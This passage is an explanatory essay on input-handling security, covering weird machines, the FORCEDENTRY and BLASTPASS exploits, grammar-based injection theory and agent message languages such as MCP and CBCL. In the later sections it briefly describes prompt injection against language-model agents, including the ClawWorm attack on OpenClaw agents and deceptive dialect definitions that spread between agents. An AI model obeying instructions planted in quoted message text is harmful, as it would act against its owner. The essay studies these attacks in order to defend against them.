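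One implementation uses linked lists, in which each entry contains the address of the next. The attacker stores and deletes pairs until the attacker's entries are next to the defender's. Flipping one bit then makes a link point one cell too far, so the program misreads the fields of an entry and treats one of the attacker's secrets as a password. When the attacker sends that secret, the program deletes three cells as if they were one entry, but the last cell holds the defender's password. The program overwrites this password with a number that the attacker can predict. The attacker sends that number and receives the defender's secret.

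The other implementation keeps the pairs in a plain array and searches it from the beginning every time. It has no links for the attacker to redirect. A flipped bit can change a password or a secret, but Dullien proves that the attacker gains no more from this than from 10,000 extra ordinary requests, which raise the chance of success by at most about one in 430,000. The array is slower, since the program may have to look through all 5,000 entries to answer one request.

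The proof applies only to a single flipped bit in a tiny program, and Dullien leaves two of its steps for readers to verify from the code. Still, the two implementations accept exactly the same very simple messages, pairs of 32-bit numbers, and only one is exploitable. The supplier therefore can't infer from a simple order format that its software will withstand a fault, and also has to consider how the software stores the orders.

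### FORCEDENTRY

Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's security team Project Zero, analysed FORCEDENTRY, an exploit by the spyware company NSO Group that built a weird machine on real phones. The research group Citizen Lab had captured a copy used against a Saudi activist. The victim didn't have to open or click on anything, because Apple's iMessage processed incoming images before displaying them.

The malicious file had a name ending in ".gif", but the phone's software ignored the name and worked out the format from the content. As a result, anyone who could send a message could reach the code for more than 20 image formats. One of these was JBIG2, which dates from the late 1990s and compresses black-and-white scans. It stores the shape of a letter once and reuses it wherever a similar letter occurs. It then corrects the copies by combining blocks of pixels with logical operations such as XOR,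 which turns a pixel on if exactly one of two inputs is on. The format has no scripts, and an image is a list of such drawing commands, which the decoder carries out in a single pass.

The decoder also had a bug when it added up several sizes. If the total exceeded the largest number it could store, the total wrapped round to a small value, and the decoder reserved too little memory. The attackers used this to make the decoder treat the page as much larger than it was, so that drawing commands could read and change memory outside the page. The logical operations could then combine any bits in that memory as well as pixels.

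Engineers can build any digital circuit from operations of this kind. The attackers used more than 70,000 drawing commands to make a small computer with registers, an adder and a circuit for comparing numbers. It searched the phone's memory and did the arithmetic for the next stage of the attack.

In Dullien's terms, the incorrect total put the decoder into a weird state, and the drawing commands became the weird machine's instructions. The attack needed the bug because the commands would otherwise only have drawn on the page. It also needed the commands to calculate where things were in memory, for which the attackers would have used a scripting language such as JavaScript in similar attacks. Apple fixed the bug in September 2021 and later reduced the number of image formats that this part of iMessage could decode.

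### A billion copies from a short message

A message can also do damage without any bug or much computing power. XML, a text format that many companies use for business documents, lets the sender define abbreviations called entities. Suppose a buyer defines the entity e0 as the word "bearing", e1 as ten copies of e0, e2 as ten copies of e1, and so on up to e9. The delivery note then contains only e9.

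Each definition multiplies the number of copies by ten. Entity e1 stands for 10 copies of the word "bearing", e2 for 100, and e9 for a billion. Since the word has seven letters, the note expands to seven billion characters, or about seven gigabytes. The message contains fewer than a thousand characters. Each further definition would add about 55 characters and multiply the expanded size by ten.

XML doesn't allow an entity to refer to itself, directly or through other entities, so the expansion always ends. The language of abbreviations is far from Turing-complete. The supplier can work out the length of the expanded note in advance by recording the expanded length of each entity (7, 70, 700 and so on), and reject the order if a number is too large. Alternatively, it can stop expanding at a fixed limit. CBCL allows at most 8,192 characters, which would stop this example at the fourth tenfold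 expansion.

Chang, Jiang and colleagues describe how a single malicious input can set off deep recursion, in which a routine keeps calling itself, and use up so much processor time or memory that a server becomes unavailable to everyone else. These attacks rarely involve unusual network traffic, so ordinary monitoring is unlikely to detect them. If the buyer sent such an input, the supplier's prices would stay the same, but the buyer would have changed what the agent can do, much as the large attachments did to the email server in *Agents of Chaos*.

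### The dispute over Turing-completeness

In his aside, Manheim blamed hacking through defined channels on people who build Turing-complete languages into them. In *The Science of Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2011) make a similar claim about software in general, attributing a huge share of insecurity to message formats that nobody can process securely because doing so would require solving an unsolvable problem.

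However, attackers don't need a Turing-complete format. Dullien's secret-keeping program accepted only pairs of numbers, and *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (Beer, 2025) describes a case from real phones. BLASTPASS was another NSO exploit, from 2023, that used the WebP image format. A WebP image can contain tables of codes for decompressing its pixels. The decoder reserved enough memory for any valid table, but checked whether a table was valid only after building it. It could therefore write past the end of the reserved memory while building an invalid table.

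Beer remembered FORCEDENTRY and expected to find another computer made of image operations, but he wrote his own parser to look for one and found none. The compressed image took up 1,052 bytes, nearly all of them tables that triggered the error. Almost all of the remaining 5.5 megabytes was metadata that appeared to arrange the phone's memory for the attack. The attack still involved a good deal of computation, because a later stage evaluated expressions using software already on the phone.

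Simple changes to ordinary network messages can also trigger vulnerabilities. *Systematically Detecting Packet Validation Vulnerabilities in Embedded Network Stacks* (2023) examines 61 vulnerabilities in six open-source programs that handle network traffic for small devices. An attacker could trigger most of them by changing one or two things in a single packet, although the connection often had to be in a particular state. This counts against the slogan, but it doesn't show that regular formats are just as risky, because network packets usually contain length fields, which Sassaman and colleagues place well above the level of complexity they recommend.

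Turing-completeness isn't enough to create an exploit either. Suppose the supplier runs each discount formula in an interpreter that gives it only the quantity and the list price. The interpreter stops the formula after 1,000 steps, and the supplier accepts the result only if it is a number from 0 to 15, which becomes the percentage discount. Even if the formula language has every feature of a general programming language, the worst a formula can do is claim a 15% discount, as long as the interpreter works correctly. Web browsers confine JavaScript from strangers in a similar way.

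The limit on steps wouldn't be enough by itself. Bratus and Smith mention the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Ethereum charges a fee for every step, so no program can run forever. But in 2016 an attacker withdrew a large part of the fund's money through calls that the fund's own code permitted. The fees limited how long the computation could take, but not who could receive the money. The supplier's interpreter is safer mainly because a formula can't access anything valuable.

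The halting problem is undecidable for Turing machines, which have unlimited memory, but no real computer has unlimited memory. Dullien notes that we can describe any real software as a finite-state machine if we allow enough states. In principle, the supplier could therefore answer every question about its own program by examining all the states. This is impractical, because a single kilobyte of memory can hold 2⁸¹⁹² different patterns, a number with nearly 2,500 digits. The literal reason real programs are hard to check is therefore that they have too many states to examine, not that the problem is undecidable.

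Dullien's definition of an exploit avoids the issue because it depends on whether an attacker can violate a security property. He considers this closer to real requirements than the popular approach of showing that an attack makes arbitrary computation possible. An attacker who wants one customer's password doesn't need arbitrary computation if a misdirected link is enough to get it.

LangSec's supporters can answer some of this, because their claim is partly about the limits of checking. According to LangSec's *The View from the Tower of Babel*, full recognition of a complex input language may be undecidable, and in that case no amount of input checking or testing will make the program secure. The supplier's confined interpreter is consistent with this, because the supplier made it secure by limiting what formulas could reach, having stopped trying to judge them in advance.

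A simple format also doesn't guarantee a simple parser. Sassaman and colleagues point out that the input-handling code in most programs has the power of a Turing machine, whether or not the format requires it. On this view, BLASTPASS supports LangSec, because the decoder acted on a table before it had finished checking it. That is a fair reply, and programmers who had followed LangSec's advice would probably have avoided the error. But it makes the theory difficult to test, since almost any exploit will involve some input that the program should have rejected. The reply also doesn't cover Dullien's linked lists, where the program recognises every message correctly and the fault is in its memory.

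Even when the computation a message can cause doesn't create a weakness, it can make the weakness easier to exploit. Beer and Groß note that reliable PDF exploits were far easier to write when the files could contain JavaScript. Without JavaScript, the makers of FORCEDENTRY had to build their own computer out of drawing commands, which very few attackers could have done.

The slogan is therefore wrong as a general explanation of exploits, but the advice behind it is still good. If the supplier leaves loops out of discount formulas, it can work out in advance how long each formula will run and what that formula can change. If the supplier allows loops, it needs to confine the interpreter, limit the number of steps and have some confidence that the interpreter has no bugs.

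### Rating agent protocols

*CBCL* applies this reasoning to the protocols agents use with each other. It compares and rates two older agent languages, KQML and FIPA-ACL, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects language models to tools and data, and natural-language messages between agents. The ratings are the author's own and are based on argument, not tests.

| Protocol | Complexity of the input language | Can agents extend it while running? | Can a receiver verify it? | Weird machine |
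|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQML | Context-free | Partly | Partly | Limited to a stack |
| FIPA-ACL | Context-free | Partly | Partly | Limited to a stack |
| MCP | Unrestricted | Yes | No | Turing-complete |
| Language-model agents | Unrestricted | Yes | No | Turing-complete |
| CBCL | Deterministic context-free | Yes | Yes | None in the parser or template expander |

The complexity column covers both a message's syntax and everything that happens when a receiver interprets it. A deterministic stack machine can recognise the nested brackets that wrap KQML and FIPA-ACL messages, but both languages are rated higher because neither standard restricts the language used inside the wrapper. *CBCL* treats context-free as the minimum for them, so a particular system could be more complex. MCP is rated unrestricted because a tool call may run arbitrary code, but an MCP server whose only tool looks up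 the price of a part would warrant a lower rating.

The weird-machine column is harder to defend because, by Dullien's definition, a weird machine's power depends on both the code and the fault that triggers it. His two implementations had the same input language, but only one gave the attacker anything useful. A table of protocols can't show such differences between implementations, so the entries are at best estimates of what an attacker might find in a typical one.

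The comparison is also uneven, because MCP's rating includes the tools behind it, while CBCL's entry for weird machines leaves out tools and whatever the receiving agent does with a message. A CBCL message can contain an English sentence in quotation marks. If the receiver passes that sentence to a language model that can run code, then by the table's standard CBCL belongs in the same class as MCP.

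## Defining the smallest message language that does the job

The supplier can decide which messages its program accepts, even though it can't know in advance which bugs the program contains. In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues advise developers to start from an explicit grammar and keep it as simple as possible. One of their examples is Elasticsearch, a search engine that let users send queries as scripts in Groovy, a general-purpose programming language. The developers tried to clean up the scripts but left in reflection, which lets a program look up and use other parts of the system it runs on. Attackers could use it to run any code on the server. Momot and colleagues think a small language made only for queries would almost certainly have prevented this.

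### Writing the order grammar

The supplier should begin by listing what buyers need to do. They have to name an item, say how many they want and when, and tell the driver how to get in. Some also want to cancel an order or claim a discount. The list should contain only tasks buyers need to do now. If the supplier adds a field for attached drawings in case a buyer wants to send one, its program will also have to handle drawings from hostile buyers, and the field will be hard to remove once a few customers rely on it.

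Next, the supplier writes rules for the messages these tasks need. Its part numbers have had no fixed form until now, so it introduces item codes of three capital letters and four digits, such as BRG4417. The rules for an order might look like this, where a vertical bar means "or":

```
order    = item "," quantity "," date "," note
item     = letter letter letter digit digit digit digit
quantity = nonzero | nonzero digit | nonzero digit digit
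date     = year "-" month "-" day
note     = 0 to 200 printable characters
```

The quantity rule allows every number from 1 to 999 and only one way to write each, because a quantity can't begin with a zero. A rule that allowed any one, two or three digits would accept 1,107 ways of writing the same 999 numbers, plus three ways of writing zero. The date rule can limit months to 01–12, but the program has to check for past dates after parsing, because whether a date has passed depends on when the order arrives.

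The supplier then looks for the weakest class of language that can express these messages. The order above is regular, so a finite-state machine can recognise it. Sassaman and colleagues advise designers to leave out recursive structures unless the job needs them, and to treat any increase in computing power as part of a formal risk assessment. A weaker class can often express features that seem to need a stronger one. For example, the supplier packs bearings into boxes, boxes into crates and crates onto pallets. A finite-state machine can handle these three levels, as it can any fixed number. Buyers also don't need to send a discount formula. If the supplier has approved ten formulas, buyers can select one with a single digit.

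If some buyers need packaging nested to any depth, the supplier could use a visibly pushdown language, a class that Lucas and colleagues date to 2004. In such a language, each symbol alone determines how the machine reading it changes its stack. For example, an opening bracket adds an item, a closing bracket removes one, and an ordinary character leaves the stack unchanged. When the supplier revises its format, an algorithm can then check that the new version accepts nothing the old one rejected, provided both versions use the same brackets. An algorithm can also check this for regular languages, but not for deterministic context-free languages in general.

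The class of the language may matter less in practice than LangSec's slogans suggest. Momot and colleagues examined 47 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and attributed none to an input language more complex than deterministic context-free. They attributed many to other failures in handling input, so a supplier that picks the right class still has to prevent those failures.

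Every length and depth also needs a limit, stated in the grammar, where the people who write the parser will see it. The note already has one. If the supplier later allows several items in one order, it should set a maximum, such as nine, even if no honest buyer would order more. The supplier can then calculate the longest possible order and reserve enough memory before reading anything.

Finally, the supplier removes fields with two meanings, which Momot and colleagues include among their seven types of error. Suppose its staff agree that a quantity of zero cancels the buyer's previous order. The pricing routine follows this rule, but the program for the monthly report, written by someone else, counts the message as an order for zero items. A separate cancellation message with an order number avoids the confusion. Units can cause the same trouble, for example if "20" means twenty single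 bearings but twenty boxes of screws.

### Counting the messages

There are 26³ combinations of three letters, 10⁴ combinations of four digits and 999 quantities. Without the date and the note, the number of possible orders is therefore

26³ × 10⁴ × 999 = 175,584,240,000,

or about 1.76 × 10¹¹. Its logarithm to base 2 is about 37, so a buyer who picks one of these orders conveys 37 bits of information, less than six printable characters can carry. A delivery date within the coming year adds 8 or 9 bits.

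The note is far larger. A note of exactly 200 characters, drawn from 95 printable ones, adds 200 × log₂ 95, or about 1,314 bits. Allowing shorter notes adds only about 0.015 bits, because nearly all possible notes have the full length. The note therefore accounts for about 97% of the bits in an order. The supplier could replace the note with a menu of sixteen standard instructions and a four-digit gate code, which together take 17 bits. The whole order would then need about 63 bits.

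The number of possible messages determines whether a program can test them all. At a million orders a second, a test program could try every combination of item and quantity in about two days, but it could never try every possible note, because there are about 10³⁹⁵ of them. Lucas and colleagues point out that most practical formats are technically finite, so a program could in theory look up each message in a table, but the table would often need more entries than there are atoms in the universe.

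The two-day test covers only single orders, but an attack may depend on a sequence of messages. With Dullien's linked lists, the attacker first had to store and delete entries in the right order. There are about 3 × 10²² possible sequences of two orders, and trying them all at the same speed would take nearly a billion years.

A small language can still express harmful orders, because the number of bits measures how much a buyer can choose, not what the choices do. A buyer with no money can order 999 of the most expensive item, and a hijacked buying agent can order 999 bearings that its owner doesn't want. Both orders fit easily into 37 bits. A message that only approves or refuses a payment carries a single bit, yet a wrong answer could cost more than any bearing order.

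The supplier could shrink the language further by accepting only the items it sells. A catalogue of 8,000 items would allow about 8 million combinations of item and quantity, or 23 bits. But the grammar would change whenever the catalogue did, and buyers with an old copy would send orders that the new grammar rejects. It is probably better to keep the grammar stable and look up the item after parsing.

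### Injection as a property of the grammar

Programs often build messages by inserting someone else's text into a template the developer wrote. In *A theory of injection-based vulnerabilities in formal grammars*, slides from a talk, Alata and Gimenez (2023) illustrate the danger with a fill-in-the-blank sentence: "Paris is to … what London is to …". Most people would write "France" and "England". Someone who knows about injection could write "o crowded for you, and that's" in the first gap and "me" in the second. The result is a correct English sentence with a completely different structure.

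The same thing can happen with orders. Suppose the supplier offers free samples on a web page. The customer types an item code, and the page's program adds the rest, so that the order reads

`[item],1,2026-11-16,ring twice`

A customer could type "BRG4417,999,2026-11-16,hello" instead of an item code. The note may contain commas and runs to the end of the line, so the quantity of 1 that the program added becomes part of the note, and the result is a valid order for 999 free bearings.

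Alata and Gimenez, in *Towards programming languages free of injection-based vulnerabilities by design*, call the developer's part of the message a template and each gap a blank. They represent the developer's intent for each blank as a symbol of the grammar or a sequence of symbols. On the sample page, the intent is "item".

Let *p* be the fixed text before the blank, *s* the fixed text after it, and *L* the language. The blank accepts every string *w* for which *pws* belongs to *L*. The developer expects only the strings that the grammar's rules can produce from the intent. If the intent can appear between *p* and *s* and the two sets of strings are equal, the template is intent-equivalent to the intent. The sample page fails this test because its blank also accepts longer strings that start with an item code and end in the middle of a note.

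The supplier can repair the template by banning commas from notes. Every valid order then contains exactly three commas, and the fixed text already has three, so the text that fills the blank can't contain a comma and only an item code fits. The repair reduces the note's capacity by about 3 bits out of 1,314, so counting the possible messages would not have revealed the problem.

Neither program has to malfunction for this attack to work. The web page inserts text as its developer intended, and the order program accepts a valid order. Alata and Gimenez argue that Dullien's theory of weird machines doesn't suit injection, because an injection can occur between two systems that never enter a weird state.

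Their definition assumes that a change in meaning appears as a change in grammatical structure. This is reasonable for orders and database queries, but it fails for the delivery note. The developer intends the note to be any text of up to 200 printable characters, and an instruction aimed at a language model can meet that requirement.

### Which grammars can be safe

Checking a template protects only one web page. Alata and Gimenez also define a stronger property called intent-security. A grammar is intent-secure for a given intent if every template where that intent can appear is intent-equivalent to it. With such a grammar, developers could write any template they liked without making injection possible.

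Unfortunately, no infinite regular language has this property for intents of any fixed length. Suppose the supplier's warehouse accepts picking lists of any length, with commas between the item codes. A program writes "BRG4417, [item], SCR0020" and fills the blank with a customer's choice. If the customer enters two codes with a comma between them, the warehouse picks four items instead of three.

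The proof shows that something similar is possible in every infinite regular language. A finite-state machine has a limited number of states, so if it reads a long enough message, it must revisit a state. Whatever it read in between can be repeated any number of times, and the message will still be valid. An attacker can therefore find a template where the developer expects one copy of something and supply an extra copy. Many familiar attacks exploit such repetition. Database queries allow any number of conditions joined by "or", and command lines allow any number of commands separated by semicolons.

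A language that contains an infinite regular language has the same weakness, at least where the developer expects a basic symbol such as a name or a number. Alata and Gimenez believe this is why injection affects nearly every family of programming languages.

With two blanks, every infinite context-free language is insecure. The attacker opens an extra level of nesting in the first blank and closes it in the second. Alata and Gimenez give an example in LDAP, a protocol for searching user directories, where a login query requires both the name and the password to match. The attacker's two entries put the password test and a false condition in a group, with "not" in front of it. The group is false whatever the password is, so its negation is true and the login succeeds.

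The table shows what an algorithm can determine. An LR(*k*) grammar is one whose strings a parser can process from left to right with a stack, looking at most *k* symbols ahead. An LR(0) grammar requires no lookahead.

| Grammar | Can an algorithm check a given template? | Can all templates be safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite language | Yes | Sometimes, and an algorithm can tell |
| Infinite regular language | Yes | No |
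| Infinite LR(0) | Yes | With one blank, sometimes, but no algorithm can always tell; with more, no |
| Infinite LR(*k*) | Yes, if the intent is one symbol or consists only of basic symbols; otherwise unknown | As for LR(0) |
| Infinite context-free in general | Only if the intent consists of basic symbols | As for LR(0) |

These results complicate the advice to choose the weakest class. An infinite regular language is always open to injection, while some context-free languages are secure with one blank. Alata and Gimenez also expect some context-sensitive languages to be secure with several. One of their constructions repeats the whole message three times, so an attacker with two blanks can change two copies but not the third, and the mismatch exposes the attack. They offer this as an intuition rather than a proof, and tripling the message's length is a serious drawback.

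Limits on length are a better remedy for the supplier, because they make the language finite and allow an algorithm to check it. They don't make it secure by themselves, since even with a limit of five items, the blank in the three-item list above still accepts up to three codes. To prevent this, the supplier can put the number of items at the front, as in "3: BRG4417, [item], SCR0020". An extra code then makes the count wrong, and the warehouse rejects the list. Alata and Gimenez mention length fields as one such protection, although LangSec's supporters generally regard them as a source of trouble. With a maximum of nine items, the language stays regular and the warehouse has only one number to check.

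Another remedy is to change the punctuation. Alata and Gimenez prove that a context-free grammar is intent-secure for any single-symbol intent if every rule begins and ends with its own symbols, which appear nowhere else in the grammar. They rewrite a list so that each element except the last opens a square bracket that closes at the end of the list, while the last element is in angle brackets. The picking list becomes

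`[BRG4417, [item, <SCR0020>]]`

where "item" marks the blank. A customer who tries to add another code has to open another square bracket, but the fixed text has no spare bracket to close it. In a variant that is easier to read, all rules can share one closing symbol, as long as the developer never wants users to enter the punctuation itself.

Comments can undo this protection. If the format ignores everything after two hyphens, the customer can add an element, close all the brackets and put the rest of the template in a comment. The supplier should therefore leave comments out of its format. The brackets also don't protect a template with two blanks. Alata and Gimenez consider their patterns too cumbersome for mainstream programming languages but practical for small specialised ones, and an order format fits that description fairly well.

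They proved that many of these checks were possible but gave no efficient algorithms for them. In an abstract published by LangSec in 2026, they present JunId, a faster algorithm for working out how an incomplete sentence can become a valid one. JunId is meant for tools that search source code for injection vulnerabilities. They verified their proofs with the proof assistant Coq.

### Languages that agents extend while running

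The supplier can publish a new version of its grammar when buyers need to say something new, but agents that meet strangers on an open network may not want to wait. For example, a buying agent might need to ask about a kind of packaging that the supplier's format has no word for, and the two agents could agree on a new message type within seconds. But a stranger's definition changes how the receiver handles later messages, so the receiver should be more suspicious of it than of an order.

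Early agent languages left this problem mostly to their users. KQML, from the 1990s, defined a wrapper with message types such as "tell" and "ask-if", and communities could agree on new types. *CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026) reports that KQML's designers thought it too early to standardise the language inside the wrapper. The later FIPA-ACL has 22 message types and a field where the sender names the content language. Both could carry languages that include first-order logic, in which no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement is valid. A supplier that received an "ask-if" message in such a language would know it was a question, but there would be no limit on the work needed to answer it.

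FIPA-ACL also defines its message types by what the sender believes, is uncertain about or chooses, none of which a receiver can check. Users can add fields whose names begin with "X-", but the standard doesn't define what they mean. According to *CBCL*, surveys of such languages found that improvised extensions produced incompatible dialects that were hard to use more widely without the original developers.

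### CBCL

Hugo O'Connor, who designed CBCL (Common Business Communication Language), took the name from a 1982 proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy. McCarthy imagined programs that could at first only order by stock number and later learn to ask about specifications and prices. O'Connor's version lets agents add such abilities while running, but keeps every message in the deterministic context-free class.

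The language has eight core message types, including "tell", "ask", "reply", "ok" and "error". Messages consist of nested lists in round brackets. A dialect is a named set of additional message types, each with a template that translates it into core messages. One example in the paper is a logistics dialect with a message type for tracking shipments. An agent could use it to send:

```
(lang logistics
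  (track-shipment "PKG-20" :route "depot"))
```

The template turns this into a "tell" message to a tracking service, with the package number, the route and a priority. The sender gave no priority, so the template fills in "normal".

Agents send dialect definitions to each other as ordinary messages. One agent can ask another whether it supports the logistics dialect and send the definition if it doesn't. The receiver reads the definition with the parser it uses for every other message, checks it against three rules and installs it if it passes. A separate format for definitions would need a second parser, which attackers could also target.

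The templates can do only three things: insert the sender's values into fixed text, choose between alternatives by comparing a value, and put several pieces in sequence. The receiver expands a template once and doesn't expand the result. If a hostile buyer used CBCL templates to define the abbreviations from the billion-bearing order, expanding e9 would produce only ten copies of the name "e8".

The first of the three rules forbids recursion. A template can't refer to itself, either directly or through other templates. The receiver checks this by listing which templates refer to which and searching for cycles.

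The second rule limits resources. Each dialect must declare its own limits, which can't exceed a nesting depth of 64, an expanded size of 8,192 characters and a verification time of 1,000 milliseconds. The logistics dialect declares a depth of 16 and a size of 4,096 characters. The receiver checks the declaration before installing the dialect and enforces the limits again whenever it expands a message. A slow machine might exceed the time limit and reject a dialect that a fast one accepts, but this should be rare because O'Connor measured checks that took a few millionths of a second.

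Under the third rule, dialects cannot redefine the eight core types. For example, no dialect can make "tell" delete a table in the receiver's database. Agents with completely different dialects can therefore still use the core messages to ask each other questions and report errors.

These rules alone wouldn't keep the language deterministic, because two deterministic languages can form a nondeterministic one when a receiver has to accept both. Suppose one dialect lists some crates and then one label per crate, while another uses two labels per crate. A stack machine can count the crates by adding a marker to its stack for each one. When it reaches the labels, it has to remove a marker for every label in the first dialect but for every two labels in the second, and it can't determine which dialect the message belongs to.

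CBCL avoids this by requiring every dialect message to begin with "lang" and the name of the dialect. The machine reads the name first and then applies that dialect's grammar, so it never has to guess. This works only if no two of an agent's dialects have the same name. CBCL identifies a dialect by a hash, a short code calculated from its full text, and rejects a second dialect that has the same name but a different hash.

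### What the CBCL proofs cover

O'Connor wrote the proofs in Lean 4, a language whose software checks each step of a proof. There are 176 theorems in about 5,400 lines, with no steps left unproved. Among other things, O'Connor proved that the parser always finishes and that it accepts exactly the messages allowed by the grammar defined in Lean. The theorems also cover the checks for the three rules, which are sound, and the installation of dialects. The language stays deterministic context-free after a dialect is installed if the dialect protects the core types and has a new name.

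This is much stronger evidence than testing, but it applies only to the Lean model and the parser that O'Connor extracted from it. The version meant for everyday use is a separate program of about 11,000 lines of Rust. Tests compare its parser with the extracted one, and other tests feed it random input. In O'Connor's security tests, the program rejected or stopped recursive templates, overly deep messages, oversized expansions and an attempt to redefine "tell". Since he designed the rules to stop these attacks, the security tests mainly confirm that the program implements the rules.

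The proofs don't cover what messages mean. A hostile buyer could define a message type called "ask-price" whose template places an order for 999 bearings, and the definition would satisfy all three rules. A definition can include example messages and their expansions, and the receiver should check that its own software produces the same results. This definition would pass that check, because its example would show an order too. Someone would have to notice that a message called "ask-price" shouldn't place an order. Dialects can also pass from agent to agent. In a simulation with 100 agents, one dialect reached all of them in about three rounds, so a misleading definition could spread quickly. CBCL supports signatures on dialects but leaves users to decide whose keys to trust.

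The proofs also don't cover the tools behind the agent or the text inside quotation marks. *CBCL* claims to address the weakness that allows prompt injection, because its parser never confuses instructions with data. That is true of the parser, but a language model that reads the quoted text can still confuse the two. *CBCL*'s example of the weakness is ClawWorm, an attack on OpenClaw agents that succeeded 64.5% of the time because the language models couldn't distinguish their owner's instructions from other text.

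CBCL also doesn't protect a program that builds messages by pasting text together. Its lists can grow by repetition, like the picking list, so a buyer's text could add elements if the program inserted it directly between the brackets. According to Alata and Gimenez's results, any grammar that allows such repetition carries this risk, even if the parser is flawless. The program should instead build the list as a data structure and convert it to text at the end.

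Some useful templates are impossible in CBCL. A dialect can't add up the lines of an invoice, calculate a checksum over other fields or check that a reply belongs to an earlier conversation. The supplier would have to write ordinary code for these tasks, and the proofs wouldn't apply to that code.

### CoordX types

CoordX, which Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe in a white paper dated 9 November 2026, allows more computation and is designed to make it predictable. Its agents add signed entries to a shared record instead of sending messages that disappear after use. Each entry has a parent, so the record forms a tree. A type is a short document that specifies which entries count and what they mean. A type for orders might let buyers add an order at the root and let only the supplier add a confirmation beneath it.

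The contents of each entry form a regular language, because they consist of simple values, such as numbers and text, nested to a depth that the type fixes. A regular language can still allow more than the job needs. For example, the format accepts any integer as a quantity, so the supplier needs a rule that rejects anything outside 1 to 999.

Such rules can do far more than CBCL's templates. They can add up the lines of an invoice or check an entry against earlier ones it cites. They can also use loops, provided the number of repetitions is set before the loop starts and doesn't depend on a condition that may never become true. A program with only such loops always finishes, so the halting problem doesn't arise. The functions that these programs can compute are called primitive recursive.

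A computation that is guaranteed to finish can still take a very long time. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that primitive recursive functions can grow extremely fast. They reply that the type, not the sender of an entry, determines how the amount of computation grows, and that a party can refuse a type that needs too much computation before accepting any entries under it. That only helps if the party can estimate the amount, and CoordX doesn't require types to declare limits, whereas CBCL requires dialects to do so. The paper supports its statements about computing power with short arguments, not machine-checked proofs, and makes no claims about speed.

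Agents extend CoordX by publishing new types. Each record refers to its type by a hash of the exact text, so nobody can change the rules after others have joined. Every party applies the type for itself and should get the same result from the same entries. However, a rule can check an entry only against that entry's own past. If two buyers claim the last crate of bearings at the same point in the record, the rules may admit both claims, and the type can only report the conflict. Types can't read a clock either, so a deadline depends on a signed entry from a party that everyone has agreed to treat as timekeeper.

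CoordX also lets anyone publish a new interpreter, the software that applies the types. The first interpreter's language guarantees that rules always finish, but another interpreter could offer more powerful features without that guarantee. A supplier that installs an interpreter from a buyer is running the buyer's code, and limiting the language of types can't protect the supplier from that code.

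## Building the parser and making both ends agree

The supplier now has a written grammar, but its actual input language is still whatever its code accepts. The code has to accept exactly the orders the grammar allows, and every other program that reads an order has to interpret it the same way.

### Checking the whole order first

LangSec's basic rule is that a program should recognise a whole message before it acts on any part of it. Many programs don't work like this. A programmer in a hurry might write the supplier's order program as follows:

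```
parts = split(message, ",")
quantity = to_number(parts[1])
reserve_stock(parts[0], quantity)
if quantity < 1 or quantity > 999: stop
book_van(parts[2])
if length(parts[3]) > 200: stop
save_order(parts)
```

Both checks are sensible, but they come too late. If the quantity is -20, the program adds 20 bearings to the recorded stock before it detects the error. If the note has 5,000 characters, the program stops without saving the order, but the van stays booked. Momot and colleagues call this shotgun parsing, because the programmer scatters checks through the code and hopes that one of them will catch each bad message.

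A program that follows LangSec's rule might look like this:

```
order = parse_order(message)
if order is INVALID: reject and stop
if order.date < today or not in_catalogue(order.item): refuse and stop
reserve_stock(order.item, order.quantity)
book_van(order.date)
save_order(order)
```

`parse_order` reads the characters and returns either a finished order or INVALID. It can't reserve stock or book anything. The later lines use the finished order and never the raw message, a separation that LangSec recommends in a handout for developers. Someone reviewing the stock routine can then rely on the quantity being between 1 and 999. If the checks were scattered through the program, the reviewer would have to work out which ones had already run on every path. The separation also lets the supplier run the parser in its own area of memory, where a fault is less likely to affect the price list.

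The third line is still necessary because parsers don't traditionally enforce higher-level rules, as Wallach noted in a keynote at the 2025 LangSec workshop. Momot and colleagues would also leave signatures and checksums to this stage. The parser finds the signature field, and another routine verifies the signature.

Full recognition requires the program to hold the entire message before acting on any of it. This hardly matters for an order, which can't exceed 223 characters. A buyer with much more to send could split it into smaller messages that the supplier can check one at a time. Momot and colleagues quote the computer scientist James Morris, who remarked in 1973 that checking the input at the start of each operation would often take more computation than the useful work. His concern was reasonable, but the order program checks the format only once, when the order arrives.

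### Seven kinds of error

Momot and colleagues list shotgun parsing as one of seven errors that make input-handling code insecure. Their examples include a 2016 flaw in Rails, a framework for building websites. A developer forgot to filter out dots, which can direct a file path to a folder outside the intended one. Nobody had specified what a valid path was, so in effect any path the operating system accepted was valid.

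Another error is to write input-handling code that is more powerful or elaborate than the language requires. The web server Nginx mishandled the lengths of message pieces. The fault took more than ten years to find, even though people had understood a very similar one in another server, Apache, since 2002. Nginx's parser was a finite-state machine, but its programmers wrote it by hand, with 57 branching statements and 272 cases for single characters. They also mixed together the rules for every part of the message, so auditors could hardly follow the code.

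The input language itself can be too complex. Adobe Reader accepted compressed images with commands that moved the position where the next pixels would go. The program didn't check that each move stayed inside the image, so an attacker could write pixel data to other parts of memory. Whether a pixel command was valid depended on the moves before it. Momot and colleagues think this dependence made the code hard to reason about and led the programmer to forget the check. Their explanation is plausible but difficult to verify.

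Two programs can also interpret the same input differently. An Android app arrives as a ZIP archive, and Android used one program to verify the archive's signature and another to install its contents. In a family of bugs known as Master Key, the two programs read different contents from the same archive, so attackers could get Android to install contents that the first program had never verified. As part of the fix, Android eventually switched to using the same parser for both jobs.

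An incomplete specification can lead to vulnerabilities even when programmers follow it. For example, an obsolete method for agreeing on an encryption key sent part of the key unencrypted. The specification explained how to process that part but said little about when a program should allow it. OpenSSL implemented the method as specified, and attackers could exploit the implementation.

Overloading a field is the error of giving it two meanings, as the supplier's staff did when they used a quantity of zero to cancel an order. The protocol computers use to set their clocks had a field for the key that authenticates a message, but one value meant no authentication was necessary. The sender fills in the field, so any attacker could choose that value.

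Finally, a program may process input that it could have recognised as invalid. Momot and colleagues put the Heartbleed bug in this class.

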